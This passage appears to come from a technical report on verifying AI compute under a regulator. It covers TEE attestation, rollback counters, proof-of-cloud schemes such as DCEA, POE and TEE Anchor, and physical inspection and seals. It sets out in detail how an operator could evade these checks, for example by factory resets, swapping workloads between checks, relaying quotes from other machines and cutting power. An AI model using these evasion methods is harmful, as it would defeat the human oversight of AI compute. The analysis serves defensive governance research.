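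Cloud providers also have a legitimate need to copy a running CVM. Live migration, which Intel TDX 1.5 supports, moves a CVM to another server, for example before maintenance. A migration has to end with exactly one copy running. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with Support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google and Intel spent two quarters of 2025 examining TDX 1.5.

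### Re-registering the platform

On servers with several Intel processors, attestation relies on platform keys that the processors share. According to Intel, the server generates these keys when it is assembled, and the BIOS stores a copy for each processor, encrypted with that processor's own hardware key. The keys that certify attestation derive from the platform keys, not from a single chip's permanent secret. If the platform keys are lost, the server can generate new ones and register again.

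An operator can deliberately give a server a new identity with the "SGX Factory Reset" option in the BIOS, but this also happens in ordinary maintenance. Under Intel's setup guide, a server must register again when somebody adds or swaps a processor, when the flash memory that holds the shared keys is wiped, and after some security updates. Even a server with a single processor must register. A regulator therefore can't treat every new identity as a sign of cheating.

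Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach explain that a factory reset generates a new Platform Instance Identity (PIID), Intel's identifier for one registration of the whole machine. A reset doesn't change the Processor Registration ID (PRID), which belongs permanently to the silicon. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) uses the PIID to identify the machine in an owner's signed statement of ownership, so statements signed before a reset no longer match the machine's PIID.

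A factory reset may change the PPID, the identifier used in the list of approved processors. Rezabek and colleagues describe the PPID as unique to the CPU, but also say that it comes from the registration process. Intel's registration service returns a PPID for "the registered platform instance", which suggests that a server gets a new PPID when it is registered again after a reset. If so, the server would no longer match its entry in the list. A regulator should test this on a real server before relying on PPIDs.

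After a reset, the operator can re-register the server as a new machine with no history. If the regulator grants 1,000 hours to every newly registered server, a server that has used up its allowance gets another 1,000. The reset also changes the sealing keys, which makes the old usage file unreadable, but the operator has no use for a record of a spent licence. If the regulator has banned the server, the ban applies only to the old identifier.

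The next quote contains an unfamiliar PIID, which could belong to a new server or to an old one after a reset. To tell which, the regulator needs the Platform Composition Manifest, in which Intel certifies that a PIID belongs to a machine with particular processors. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by Benny_Intel on Intel's forum, announces a tool that reads PIIDs from quotes, certificates and registration manifests, and PRIDs from the manifests. The regulator should therefore ask for these documents at every registration and record allowances and bans against the PRIDs, so that the operator gains nothing from a factory reset.

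### Attesting, then replacing the workload

A quote describes a CVM at the moment the processor signs the quote, but the regulator relies on it afterwards. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. The operator can pass a check honestly, then shut down the approved CVM and start another one that trains an unapproved model.

Suppose the regulator checks the rack every hour on the hour, and the operator needs ten minutes to stop one CVM, start another and load its weights. After the 9:00 check, the operator can run the unapproved model from 9:10 to 9:50 and have the approved CVM back for the 10:00 check. The unapproved model can therefore run for 40 minutes of every hour, or 16 hours a day. Every quote is genuine and describes the software that was running when the processor signed it.

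If the operator changes the workload inside a CVM without restarting it, a later quote might reveal the change on TDX, provided the program properly records the new model in the runtime registers. AMD's launch digest would not reveal it. Restarting the CVM clears the record on TDX, though the regulator would see a new public key.

This attack would also bypass the usage meter if it were only a program in the approved CVM, since the program doesn't run while the unapproved CVM has the GPU. The licence example avoids this problem by assuming that the GPU can't work without the metering program. Existing GPUs don't have this restriction. They count operations and memory accesses for debugging, but O'Gara and colleagues note that the user can reset those counters.

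### Hardware and TPM counters

A monotonic counter can go up but never down, and keeps its value when the power is off. To detect an old file, a program can use one as follows:

1. Before saving, the program raises the counter, say from 41 to 42.
2. It seals its state together with the number 42 and writes the file to disk.
3. After a restart, it opens the file that the operator supplies and reads the counter.
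4. If the file and the counter both contain 42, it continues. If the file contains a lower number, it refuses to run.

The counter can also expose a second copy if both copies must use the same counter. If the first copy raises it from 42 to 43, the second copy's increment returns 44 instead of 43, which shows that something else has used the counter. The second copy must check the counter before answering requests as well as before saving, or it could still give out-of-date answers.

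If the power fails between steps 1 and 2, the counter reads 42 and the newest file on disk contains 41, exactly as if the operator had restored an old file. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) explains that the program cannot tell a rollback from a crash. The known solutions either change the hardware or save each operation in two stages and replay it after a crash. Replaying works only if the operation always gives the same result, which rules out programs that make random choices.

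Saving the file before raising the counter would avoid locking out an honest operator after a crash, but the program would then have to accept a file one step ahead of the counter. A dishonest operator could repeatedly cut the power between the two steps and try different inputs from the same state.

The GPU licence doesn't need a sealed file if the counter records the hours. The chip raises the counter by one, then allows one hour of work. The operator loses at most an hour in a crash, and the licence runs out after 1,000 increments.

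Counters are slow. SGX offered them on some processors through Intel's Management Engine, a separate controller, and *A Last-Level Defense for Application Integrity and Confidentiality* (2023) reports a limit of 20 increments a second. That is fast enough for an hourly meter, but a server that logs 1,000 requests a second would have to save log entries in batches of at least 50, and a crash could lose a batch.

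Hardware counters can also wear out. *CRISP* (2024), which presents a storage system for confidential cloud software, reports that speed and usage limits made the SGX counters impractical, and that TPM counters have the same problems. It describes the counter in a Replay Protected Memory Block, a feature of some embedded flash storage, as a better choice because it lasts much longer and responds faster.

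A TPM counter has other weaknesses. The CVM must verify that it is connected to the right TPM, since the operator could connect it to another one with a lower count. If the TPM is a vTPM run by the host, the operator can copy the file that contains its counter. Rezabek and colleagues note that vTPMs save and transfer their state when a virtual machine suspends, resumes or moves, and that a compromised host can undermine them. Putting the vTPM inside the CVM hides its state from the host, but the vTPM still has to save that state somewhere.

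Hardware counters also tie a program to one machine. If a server fails, its CVM can't continue elsewhere with the same counter, because the counter is meant to prevent this. A trusted party has to help move the CVM, which is a serious drawback for a cloud provider that often moves CVMs between servers.

### Groups of TEEs that remember for one another

TEEs on different machines can replace a slow counter by keeping the latest number in memory for each other. ROTE (2017) does this with counters that a group of machines agrees on, and *A Last-Level Defense* presents it as a way to avoid slow counters in non-volatile memory. Nimble (2023) provides rollback protection for confidential cloud services. Some later systems offer virtual counters as a service.

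Suppose the group has five members. Before the metering program acts on a new state, it sends them the state's number and waits for three to confirm. After a restart, it requests the latest stored number from three members. Any two sets of three out of five overlap, so at least one of the three has the correct number.

This fails if the operator can reset members. Suppose members 1, 2 and 3 confirm number 42, and the operator then resets 1 and 2 to an earlier state. When the program restarts, the operator lets it reach only members 1, 2 and 4, none of which has a record of 42, so the program would accept an old file.

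Requiring more confirmations helps. With n members, q confirmations and at most r members that the operator can reset, the overlap must exceed r:

2q − n > r

With five members and two resets, q has to be 4. Any two sets of four members then share at least 8 − 5 = 3 members, so at least one shared member has not been reset. The group can then keep working with at most one member offline. Each update also requires communication over the network.

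If the operator runs all five members, it can reset all of them, and no value of q helps. After such a reset, the group must either refuse to continue or trust whatever state the operator supplies. The regulator would need to keep most of the members in buildings the operator doesn't control.

Wilde and colleagues describe other ways for outside parties to keep a record of a program's state. Some platforms record each state on a blockchain, which limits the program to the blockchain's speed. Others rely on a fixed set of clients who watch for forks, which makes it hard to add or remove clients. The clients also have to communicate with each other, because if the operator shows one history to the regulator and another to the tenant's customers, neither will notice until they compare records.

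It is simpler for the CVM to create a new identity key each time it starts, and for the regulator to accept only one key per licence. A second copy has a different key, so the regulator can refuse it. If the operator reports a crash, the regulator accepts the new key and cancels the old one. The old copy may still be running, but it can no longer get anything from the regulator.

Strict rollback protection also blocks honest repairs, since an operator sometimes has to restore a backup after a faulty update damages the data. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) proposes secure rollbacks that leave a record for auditors. A regulator could allow a rollback if the operator announced it first and the record showed how far back it went.

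### A counter held by the verifier

The regulator can also keep the count on its own computer, where the operator can't restore an old copy. But the regulator has to grant allowance before the GPU does the work, since the monthly readings in the licence example failed because they came afterwards.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a circuit that lets a chip work only while it has a licensed allowance. The allowance is zero whenever the chip powers on. To get more, the chip generates a random nonce, its owner sends the nonce to the regulator, and the regulator signs a licence that is valid only for that nonce. The chip checks the signature, adds the allowance, and counts down as it works until it reaches zero and stops.

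Suppose the regulator divides the 1,000 hours into ten licences of 100 hours and subtracts 100 hours from the total each time it issues one. If the operator restarts the chip after 30 hours, it loses the remaining 70. The old licence won't work because the chip has a new nonce. Copying gains nothing either, because each additional copy or chip has its own nonce and needs its own licence.

The chip must never save its unused allowance where the operator can reach it, because that would bring back the sealed-file problem. The server's main memory is also a poor place for it, because DDRop can restore old memory contents while a CVM is running. Petrie's design stores the allowance inside the chip. It puts thousands of these circuits in every AI chip, each controlling a small but essential operation, so that disabling a few would achieve little. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would occupy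 about 0.5% of an H100's area. They hold only the regulator's public key, so the operator has no secret to extract from them.

An honest operator loses any remaining allowance when a machine crashes. With 100-hour licences and crashes at random times, the average loss is 50 hours. Smaller licences waste less but need more messages, and a network failure could stop the chips. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, to give people time to find another way to deliver new ones. The regulator's signing key also becomes a target because a thief could issue unlimited licences, and a saboteur who destroyed every copy could disable all the chips.

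### Repeated attestation

Counters can limit how much a chip works, but they don't show which model it runs. To narrow the gap between check and use, the regulator has to check again, at times the operator can't predict. If checks arrive at random, on average k times an hour, and the unapproved model needs h hours, the chance that no check arrives while it runs is

e<sup>−kh</sup>

With one check an hour and a five-hour job, the chance is about 0.7%. This assumes that the operator can't restore the approved CVM before the reply is due. If restoring it takes ten minutes, a one-minute deadline would be short enough.

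The operator could instead keep the approved CVM running to answer the regulator while another CVM used its GPU. The regulator should therefore require a new GPU report with every answer, obtained through the same encrypted session as before. The second CVM would have to negotiate new keys with the GPU, which should end the first CVM's session. The reviewed agent could then report the break.

The regulator can also require the same CVM key at each check. As long as the key exists only in the CVM's memory, a matching key shows that the CVM hasn't restarted since the last check. But restarts are common. A fleet of 10,000 GPUs with eight per server has 1,250 servers, and if each restarts once a month, the regulator has about 42 restarts a day to investigate. Repeated checks also don't prevent relay attacks.

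### Whether a physical device does better

To reset a usage count, the operator needs access to the memory that holds it. A GPU that an engineer has inspected and sealed can still lose power, and if its usage total is on the server's disk, the operator can then restore an old total, as in the licence example. A counter made of fuses inside a processor can resist an operator who attacks only through software, even if nobody has inspected the server.

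| Where the count is | Software-level operator | Physical-level operator |
|---|---|---|
| TEE's private memory | can erase it | can erase it, and may be able to restore old contents |
| Server's disk, or a vTPM run by the host | can restore an old copy | can restore an old copy |
| TPM or protected flash on the motherboard | can only raise it | may be able to replace the part or intercept its messages |
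| Fuses inside the chip | can only raise it | would have to alter the chip itself |
| Regulator's computer | cannot reach it | cannot reach it |

Erasing a count is less useful to the operator than restoring an old one, because a chip can treat a blank count as a used-up licence. Physical inspection helps most when the count is stored in a separate part on the motherboard. An engineer can confirm that the part is the original and seal the chassis around it. The seal then has to last until the next visit, often months later, so physical inspection also leaves a gap between check and use.

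AI accelerators seem to have very little secure persistent memory. According to Petrie, NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 NVL describes a security device that checks the GPU's firmware before it starts and rejects older versions. To do this, the hardware has to store the lowest version it may accept, even through a power cut. Petrie infers that the H100 has some secure persistent memory but could not establish how much of it was free, and guessed that there were tens or perhaps hundreds of unused fuse bits.

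If each fuse bit records one increment, 100 spare bits could meter the 1,000-hour licence in ten-hour steps, but this would use them all, and the GPU could never have another licence of that kind. According to Petrie's later work, a licence every day for five years would need about 2,000 bits. The chip also needs a high voltage to write each bit, and the operator might interfere with the supply, so a careful design would confirm that the bit had changed before allowing any work.

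O'Gara and colleagues discuss flash memory for counts that rise more quickly. Flash is slow and wears out, so the chip could keep the running total in ordinary memory and copy it to flash once an hour. A capacitor would supply the power to save the final value when the electricity fails. Without the capacitor, an operator who cut the power 59 minutes after each save could keep almost all of the chip's use out of the count. Rounding the total up each time the chip starts would also prevent this. O'Gara and colleagues present these as design options that still need research, so a regulator cannot assume that a GPU bought today has them.

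No form of attestation can stop an operator from switching the machine off, blocking its network connection or destroying the disk that holds the log. The regulator then receives no answer and cannot tell remotely whether the cause is a crash, a broken cable or a refusal. A chip that needs regular licences limits the harm, because it stops working when its allowance runs out, even if no one can reach it. Today's GPUs work without licences, so a rack that stops responding may be off or may be training another model.

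## Proving which provider's hardware a TEE runs on

An attestation quote doesn't show which building a machine is in, which an engineer standing beside the rack would know. The regulator needs this information because an interposer attack requires physical access to the machine. Proof of cloud is meant to provide it. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use the term for cryptographic evidence that the attesting machine is in a facility run by an identifiable provider. The regulator then relies on the chip vendor to vouch for what the processor runs and on the provider to vouch for where it is.

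Cloud customers already rely on the provider not to open its machines. With proof of cloud, a named company signs a statement that makes this reliance explicit. The host software may still be hostile, but the company has to guard its buildings and certify only the machines inside them. Flashbots' *Cloud Runtime Assurance & TEE Attestations* describes the simplest version, in which the provider supplies, along with the attestation, the list of processor identifiers discussed earlier.

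### Mixing evidence from two machines

Another approach uses the TPM that many cloud servers contain. Every TPM has a permanent endorsement key, and the provider can issue a certificate for it. The regulator asks the CVM for an Intel quote and the server for a TPM quote, with the same nonce in both. If both are valid and describe the same software, the CVM seems to be in the provider's building.

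Rezabek and colleagues describe a "mix-and-match" attack on this reasoning. Suppose the tenant has a server fitted with an interposer in its own workshop and also rents an unmodified server from the cloud provider. It starts the approved CVM in the workshop. When the regulator sends the nonce 88f3, the workshop server's processor signs the Intel quote. The tenant forwards the TPM request to the rented server, whose TPM signs the other document. Both documents contain 88f3 and have valid certificates. Their software records also match, because two machines that start the same software produce the same hashes. The regulator therefore receives two accurate documents that appear to come from the same server, although the CVM is running in the workshop.

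Only half of the evidence here comes from the wrong machine, whereas in the earlier exchange with machines A and B, the whole quote came from the wrong machine. Checking each half separately therefore can't reveal the problem.

### How DCEA joins the two halves

Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to stop this attack. It makes the Intel quote refer to a key that depends on the server's TPM. It also uses the TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs), which, like the RTMRs on TDX, software can only extend. The register values below are invented.

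1. Measured launch: as the server starts, its firmware records the early boot in PCRs 0 to 7 of the physical TPM. Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), a processor feature that measures software during launch, then records the hypervisor, the vTPM program and an attestation agent in PCRs 17 and 18. Suppose these registers now contain 2ab0 and 77e1.

2. Sealing: the vTPM creates a signing key that works only while PCRs 17 and 18 contain 2ab0 and 77e1. If somebody starts the server with a modified hypervisor or vTPM, the registers contain other values and the physical TPM refuses to release the key. The physical TPM also signs a hash of the vTPM's public key, which connects that key to the provider's certificate.

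3. Binding: the CVM hashes the vTPM's public key together with the nonce and puts the result in report_data, so the Intel quote covers it.

4. Composite check: the regulator follows one certificate chain to Intel and the other to the provider, and looks for its nonce in both documents. It confirms that the key behind the vTPM's quote is the one whose hash appears in the Intel quote. It then compares the software records.

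The last comparison works because a vTPM has its own PCRs, which record how the CVM started. PCR 0 covers the same firmware as MRTD, and groups of other PCRs cover the same software as the RTMRs. The register values may not match directly, so a program inside the CVM may have to recompute them from the boot log.

DCEA defeats the simple form of mix-and-match, in which the workshop CVM includes the hash of one vTPM key and the tenant presents a quote signed with another. But the CVM learns the vTPM's public key from the host software, which the tenant controls in the workshop. A more careful tenant might still pass DCEA's check by giving the CVM the rented server's vTPM key from the start and forwarding every request to that server.

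Rezabek and colleagues answer that a proxy can't use the sealed key on a machine with different software. This is true if the key is copied, but in a forwarding attack the key stays on the rented server, which did start the approved software. To prevent this, that software would have to refuse requests made on behalf of a CVM elsewhere, and a reviewer would have to confirm that it does. A later section examines whether DCEA's security theorem covers this case.

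A more direct fix would be for the provider to certify each server's TPM and processor identifier together. The workshop processor's identifier would then not match the one certified with the rented server's TPM.

Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach also suggest time limits to expose long relay paths. These limits would do little to expose a relay to a nearby machine, because TPM quotes are as slow and variable as the other signed quotes discussed earlier.

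### Two settings and their overheads

DCEA has one version for managed CVMs and another for bare metal. With a managed CVM, the provider runs the hypervisor and the vTPM, and certifies the vTPM's key through its own certificate authority. With bare metal, the customer rents a whole server and installs their own hypervisor, while the provider supplies the building and a physical TPM.

Bare metal gives stronger evidence because PCRs 17 and 18 record the host software. The regulator can examine that software if it is open source, and changing it disables the vTPM's key. In the managed setting, the regulator relies on the provider to run the vTPM honestly. Rezabek and colleagues describe the provider in this setting as an adversary who controls the host software, but their summary of attacks treats the host operating system as trusted and relays as irrelevant. A regulator who suspects the provider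 should not accept the summary's assumptions.

The host can also copy a saved virtual machine that already contains a vTPM key. Two CVMs then have the same key, and a verifier can't distinguish them. Rezabek and colleagues propose a public registry of vTPM keys in which duplicates would show up. This resembles the earlier remedy for copied CVMs, where the regulator accepts only one key per licence.

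They built their prototype on Google Cloud and timed the parts separately, with 500 runs of each.

| Operation | Average time |
|---|---|
| Quote from a physical TPM | 0.55 s |
| Quote from a vTPM | 0.3 s |
| TDX attestation on Google Cloud | 0.05 s |
| TDX attestation on a local bare-metal server | 1.1 s |
| Comparing the software records | 0.2 s |

The reported total of about 0.6 seconds fits the managed setting (0.3 + 0.05 + 0.2). With the physical TPM and the local server's figure, the total is 1.85 seconds, or about 1.3 if the two quotes run in parallel. Either delay is negligible in an hourly check. The larger obstacle is that the provider has to offer TPM access and measured launch, and issue suitable certificates.

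### Signing the machine's identity

Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE) needs no TPM. The owner signs a statement that it owns the machine with a particular PIID, the resettable identifier described in the last section. The certificate accompanying a TDX quote contains the same PIID, so the regulator only has to compare the two. According to Bronk and colleagues, the verifier learns the owner's identity without relying on an attestation service or on a claim from the platform itself.

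Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate CRL Spec 1.4* defines the PIID and the PPID as independent of the firmware version, so an owner can install a security update without re-signing every endorsement. For the same reason, an endorsement gives no evidence about the hypervisor. A provider could run a modified one on a properly endorsed machine and try to learn secrets from the CVM's behaviour. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach regard POE and DCEA as complementary, with POE identifying the owner and DCEA checking the host software.

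*TEE Anchor*, which Sakurai published in September 2026, applies much the same idea to Intel, AMD and Arm. An organisation extracts the processor's unique identifier from vendor-signed evidence and puts it in the kind of certificate that websites use, signed by its own certificate authority. The verifier checks the quote as usual and then compares the identifiers. Any organisation, including a bank or a regulator, can issue these certificates, and can revoke one as soon as it sells or loses a machine, without waiting for the chip vendor.

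The extra check took about 5.2 milliseconds on TDX, or 36% of the time for ordinary verification. Sakurai argues that avoiding TPMs also avoids attacks on them, such as TPM-Fail, which needs no physical access. Without TPMs, however, the verifier gets no evidence about the host software and relies on the organisation to guard its machines and obtain them through a sound supply chain.

AMD has a narrower mechanism, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key. AMD derives this key from a seed assigned to a registered cloud provider, which can then load the key onto its processors. A processor signs its attestation reports with this key instead of its chip-specific one, so the key's certificate identifies the provider. Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as reserving this mechanism for cloud companies.

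Like the list of approved processors, endorsements of processor identifiers stop an attacker from using a key stolen from an outside server, but not one stolen from an endorsed machine. Sakurai also writes that a report relayed from another machine can't match the organisation's certificate, but this holds only if the other machine is outside the organisation. If the operator owns both machines in the slot 7 exchange, A has a genuine endorsement and B can still answer through it. POE has the same limit, and so does DCEA if A supplies all the evidence. In these cases, each method can show that some machine in the provider's fleet signed the quote, but not that it was the machine in slot 7, which the regulator asked about.

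### Witnesses and a shared registry

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group that grew out of blockchain projects, asks people other than the machine's owner to confirm that a particular processor is under a particular provider's control. It records the processor's identifier and location in a signed, append-only registry. According to Sakurai, several independent organisations manage the registry, and additions need a majority vote.

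The scheme has three levels: human witnesses, a DCEA-style link to a TPM, and continuous monitoring. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reported in 2026 that only the first was operating and that the public couldn't yet search the registry. The essay also expresses doubt that the method can scale, because witnesses have to verify each processor. The firm with 10,000 GPUs would need witnesses to verify 2,500 processors if each server has two.

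The witness is valuable to the regulator because the operator is no longer the only source for the statement about custody. The visit is close to physical attestation, although a witness who reads an identifier may not have looked for an interposer. The visit also can't show where the machine goes afterwards, which is why the third level exists.

| Method | What is signed | Who must be honest, besides the chip vendor | What stays open |
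|---|---|---|---|
| DCEA | a TPM's certificate, and quotes that link the CVM to it | the provider, and the TPM's maker | forwarded TPM requests, physical tampering by the provider |
| POE | the server's PIID | the owner | host software, stale inventory, tampering by the owner |
| TEE Anchor | the processor's identifier | the organisation that issues the certificate | host software, stale inventory, tampering by the organisation |
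| Proof of Cloud registry | the processor's identifier and location | most of the registry's members, and the witnesses | later movement, tampering after the visit |

None of these methods signs a GPU's identity, so the regulator still needs the reviewed agent and its encrypted session with each GPU to conclude that the GPUs are in the same building.

### What providers offer

Platform support depends on what counts as proof of the provider. The table combines the platform survey by Rezabek and colleagues with the assessment in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

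| Provider | Provider-signed evidence of custody | Parts needed for DCEA with TDX |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | yes, for Nitro | none, because it doesn't offer TDX |
| Microsoft Azure | yes, through the vTPM's certificate | managed setting only |
| Google Cloud | none bound to an ordinary TDX or SEV-SNP report | both settings |
| OVH | none | bare metal, with a physical TPM only by special arrangement |

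Amazon's Nitro relies on Amazon's hypervisor for isolation and doesn't encrypt memory. Its attestation is a single document signed by Amazon, which makes it easy to check, but Nitro can't resist an Amazon insider with physical access. Azure's certificate identifies Microsoft as the host, but the Intel quote beneath it still covers only the paravisor described earlier. Outsiders can't confirm that the running paravisor matches its published source because they have no reproducible build.

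Google signs certificates for its vTPMs, and these certificates include the virtual machine's project and instance number. But an ordinary TDX quote from Google Cloud doesn't refer to the vTPM. Google also publishes the firmware that its CVMs use, so someone could run the same firmware on their own machine and get a quote with the same measurements. DCEA connects the quote to the vTPM certificate that Google already issues.

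Google also sells a restricted service called Confidential Space, which runs customers' containers (packaged applications) and issues Google-signed tokens for them. According to the essay, which gives no outcome, Google was working on a way to link ordinary CVMs' TDX quotes to its own machines, possibly for release by the end of June 2026.

POE would suit smaller hosts such as OVH, whose TDX quotes currently look the same as those from a machine in a garage. When the essay appeared, Intel had published the design but not the tools. Benny_Intel announced a tool for reading identifiers, which is a first step. Intel plans to include endorsements in the quotes themselves, which would replace any separate system, so the essay argues that operators have little reason to build one.

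### Would a provider tamper with its own machines?

All of these methods assume that whoever has custody of the machine leaves the hardware alone. Rezabek and colleagues defend this on economic grounds. An attack on its own hardware would cost a cloud provider far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. If G is the gain, L the loss on exposure and p the chance of exposure, the provider should refrain when

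pL > G

This is a strong argument for an ordinary customer, whose data are worth little compared with a cloud business. A hardware attack would also need several people to obtain the equipment, get it past the guards, install it on a running server and recover the data. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who says that ordering staff to steal from customers makes no business sense because "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business".

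In the same inequality, G is higher for the regulator's rack because a hidden training run could be worth a great deal. The value of p is lower because the tenant is colluding and won't complain, and because the provider's own technicians can fit the interposer during routine maintenance. Guards and biometric locks keep strangers out but don't restrain the provider, which employs the guards.

A secret government order can also change the provider's calculation, because the provider is less likely to be exposed and can later say that it had no choice. The essay cites national security letters, which are US demands for records that the recipient is forbidden to disclose, and puts their number at more than 11,000 in 2023. This figure shows that secret orders are common, but ordering a provider to install an interposer is very different from demanding records, and the essay cites no case of it.

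It does describe a less conspicuous possibility, in which a compelled operator captures data from the network and other interfaces around the TEE. Under a treaty, the government that can compel the operator may also be the party whose compliance is in question.

An insider could attack without the company's orders, because the employee might collect a bribe while the company bears most of the reputational loss. According to the essay, the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes once someone has reached the machine. Some insiders might not need to touch the machine. The host gives each CVM a set of ACPI tables, which describe the hardware and can contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs. In an attack called BadAML, these programs read and write the CVM's private memory. TDX firmware can record the tables in RTMR[0], but according to the essay, Google publishes no signed values to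 compare them with.

DCEA's measured launch could expose a hypervisor that an insider has modified, but it wouldn't detect an interposer. Rezabek and colleagues exclude physical tampering from their threat model, so they assume the provider is honest about its hardware.

The provider may also not control everything it vouches for. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out that one company may make a server, another assemble it, a third manage its software and a fourth sell access to it. Any of them could have tampered with the machine before the provider endorsed it. A machine also keeps its identity after it leaves the provider, so a stolen server that nobody has reset can pass as a cloud machine until its endorsement expires or the provider revokes it. A dishonest provider could delay the revocation.

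The most serious objection for the regulator is that the provider may be the party under examination. If the operator signs the POE, the signature is not independent evidence for the claim the regulator wanted to check. The operator can endorse a server in an unguarded warehouse as easily as one in its main data centre, and can issue a certificate for that server's TPM. DCEA then combines an honest statement from Intel with a possibly false one from the operator.

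The signature still has some value because it commits the operator to a claim about where a specific machine is. If an inspector later finds that machine somewhere else, the operator can't deny having made the claim. How much this deters cheating depends on how often inspectors check.

Proof of cloud is therefore most useful to the regulator when the tenant is the suspect and the provider has no stake in the result. The tenant would then find it much harder to run the approved CVM in a workshop and claim that it runs in the cloud. When the operator is the suspect, the regulator needs someone else to endorse the machines. TEE Anchor would let the regulator sign the identifiers itself, but the regulator would first have to establish which machines they belong to and where those machines are.

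### Giving the audit to a neutral host

Some of the work could be done outside the operator's building. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) proposes running automated audits of secret software inside a TEE. A publicly inspectable audit program receives the secret code or model weights, runs the agreed tests and issues a quote containing the test settings, the result and a hash of the code or weights. The regulator learns the result without receiving the weights, and can then look for the same hash in the quote from the machine that runs the model.

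Because TEE.fail made it cheap to forge quotes, Imamura recommends that the audit be hosted by a neutral third party with no reason to forge a result for the developer or steal the developer's files. A cloud provider that meets this condition is a natural candidate because outsiders can't easily reach its machines. A provider that owns a share of the developer or trains competing models would have difficulty meeting it.

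The proposal is at an early stage. Imamura's prototype used SGX to run a security scanner on Python scripts, but testing a large model would need a confidential GPU. A developer could also run many audits and submit only the favourable results, so the regulator would have to prescribe the tests and, as with the safety test discussed earlier, count the attempts.

The regulator could ask several hosts in different countries to repeat the audit and compare the results. This makes a forged result harder to hide because, if the tests are repeatable, a single honest host's result would disagree with it. But it also gives more hosts a chance to steal the weights. If each of three hosts independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all three are corrupt is 0.0125%, but the chance that at least one is corrupt is about 14%.

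A neutral host can test the approved model, but it can't house the operator's entire fleet without becoming the operator. The rack therefore stays with the operator, and the regulator still has to trust the rack's own quote to confirm that the model running there has the same hash as the tested model.

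## What physical inspection proves about AI hardware

A regulator that doesn't want to depend on a server's own attestation quote can send an engineer to inspect the hardware. The engineer can find things that no quote covers, such as an interposer under a memory module or a ninth GPU in an eight-GPU server. But the operator can alter the machine after the engineer leaves, and some parts are too small for anyone to examine.

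### Counting the chips and opening the machines

An inspection usually starts with the operator's list of every GPU by serial number and position, which the engineer compares with the hardware. A registry that tracked each chip from factory to destruction would also let the regulator ask about chips that the operator bought but didn't declare. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers such registries achievable in the near term, since fewer than two dozen factories made advanced chips in 2023. A serial number is only a label, so the engineer should also unplug each server from the network, have its GPUs sign a nonce, and record their keys.

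Physical inspection establishes which GPUs were in the room on the day of the visit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates it as usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. The same paper cites a four-level scale for AI audits by Brundage and colleagues. The top level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, which they consider not yet feasible.

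Opening every server would take too long, so the engineer would open a random sample. If the operator has tampered with a fraction p of the servers and the engineer checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one altered server is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, tabulates the chance that inspection finds an altered server. If 1% of the servers are altered, 100 checks find at least one 63% of the time, and 300 checks do so 95% of the time, regardless of fleet size. These figures assume that a check always reveals tampering.

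Sampling works best when the operator has to tamper with many machines. In a fleet of 1,250 servers, a sample of 300 has a 24% chance of including any particular one. An operator who wants to steal a signing key needs to open only one server, so the regulator would probably miss that server.

### What the engineer can miss

Opening a chassis exposes added boards and cables but not changes inside a chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that nobody can feasibly verify the whole structure of a finished leading-edge chip, and that any technique that might do so would destroy the chip. Cankaya cites researchers who hid a malicious change by altering a chip's dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. The change added no circuits and didn't alter the layout, so it would be very hard to detect even with an electron microscope.

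It is unclear whether newer chips help attackers or inspectors more. O'Gara and colleagues point out that the chips' complexity makes it harder for an attacker to find the right place to alter, but also makes a hidden alteration harder to detect.

The regulator can destroy a few randomly chosen chips to learn about the batch, but this doesn't rule out problems in the chips that remain in the rack. An engineer can confirm that a remaining GPU looks like NVIDIA's and that nobody has attached anything to it, but the regulator still has to trust NVIDIA and its factory about what is inside.

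The regulator also has to trust the engineer, whom the operator might bribe. The operator, in turn, worries that an inspector will plant a device or copy the model's weights. Cankaya suggests that the operator could insist on teams of inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch each other. That would also make bribery harder.

Even a perfect inspection is evidence only about the machine's state at the time of the inspection. Someone can fit an interposer in minutes, so the regulator needs either to keep watching the machine or to have a way to tell later whether anyone has opened it.

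### Seals and enclosures

A seal is a tamper-evident measure, which O'Gara and colleagues define as one that lets an inspector notice tampering quickly and cheaply but doesn't prevent it. The engineer puts a seal with a unique pattern across the joint of the chassis and photographs it. Opening the chassis should damage the seal. On the next visit, the engineer compares the seal with the photograph.

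A simple seal sends no alarm when it is broken. If the operator breaks it in February and the engineer returns in June, the regulator will have accepted months of quotes from an opened machine. The operator may also replace the seal convincingly. In *Part II* of a report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), Petrie and Aarne (2025) mention that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals. They think it would be difficult to do this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing. As with sampling, that is less reassuring if the operator needs to tamper with only one machine.

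A tamper-responsive enclosure reacts to tampering immediately. In some designs, a fine conducting mesh runs through the walls, and a circuit constantly measures its resistance or capacitance, which changes if somebody drills through. Other designs send radio waves around the inside and measure the reflections. When a reading changes, the enclosure can delete its keys or disable the chip, for example by discharging capacitors into it or igniting a thin layer of reactive metal on its surface. The sensors need power even while the machine is in transit, so the enclosure needs a battery.

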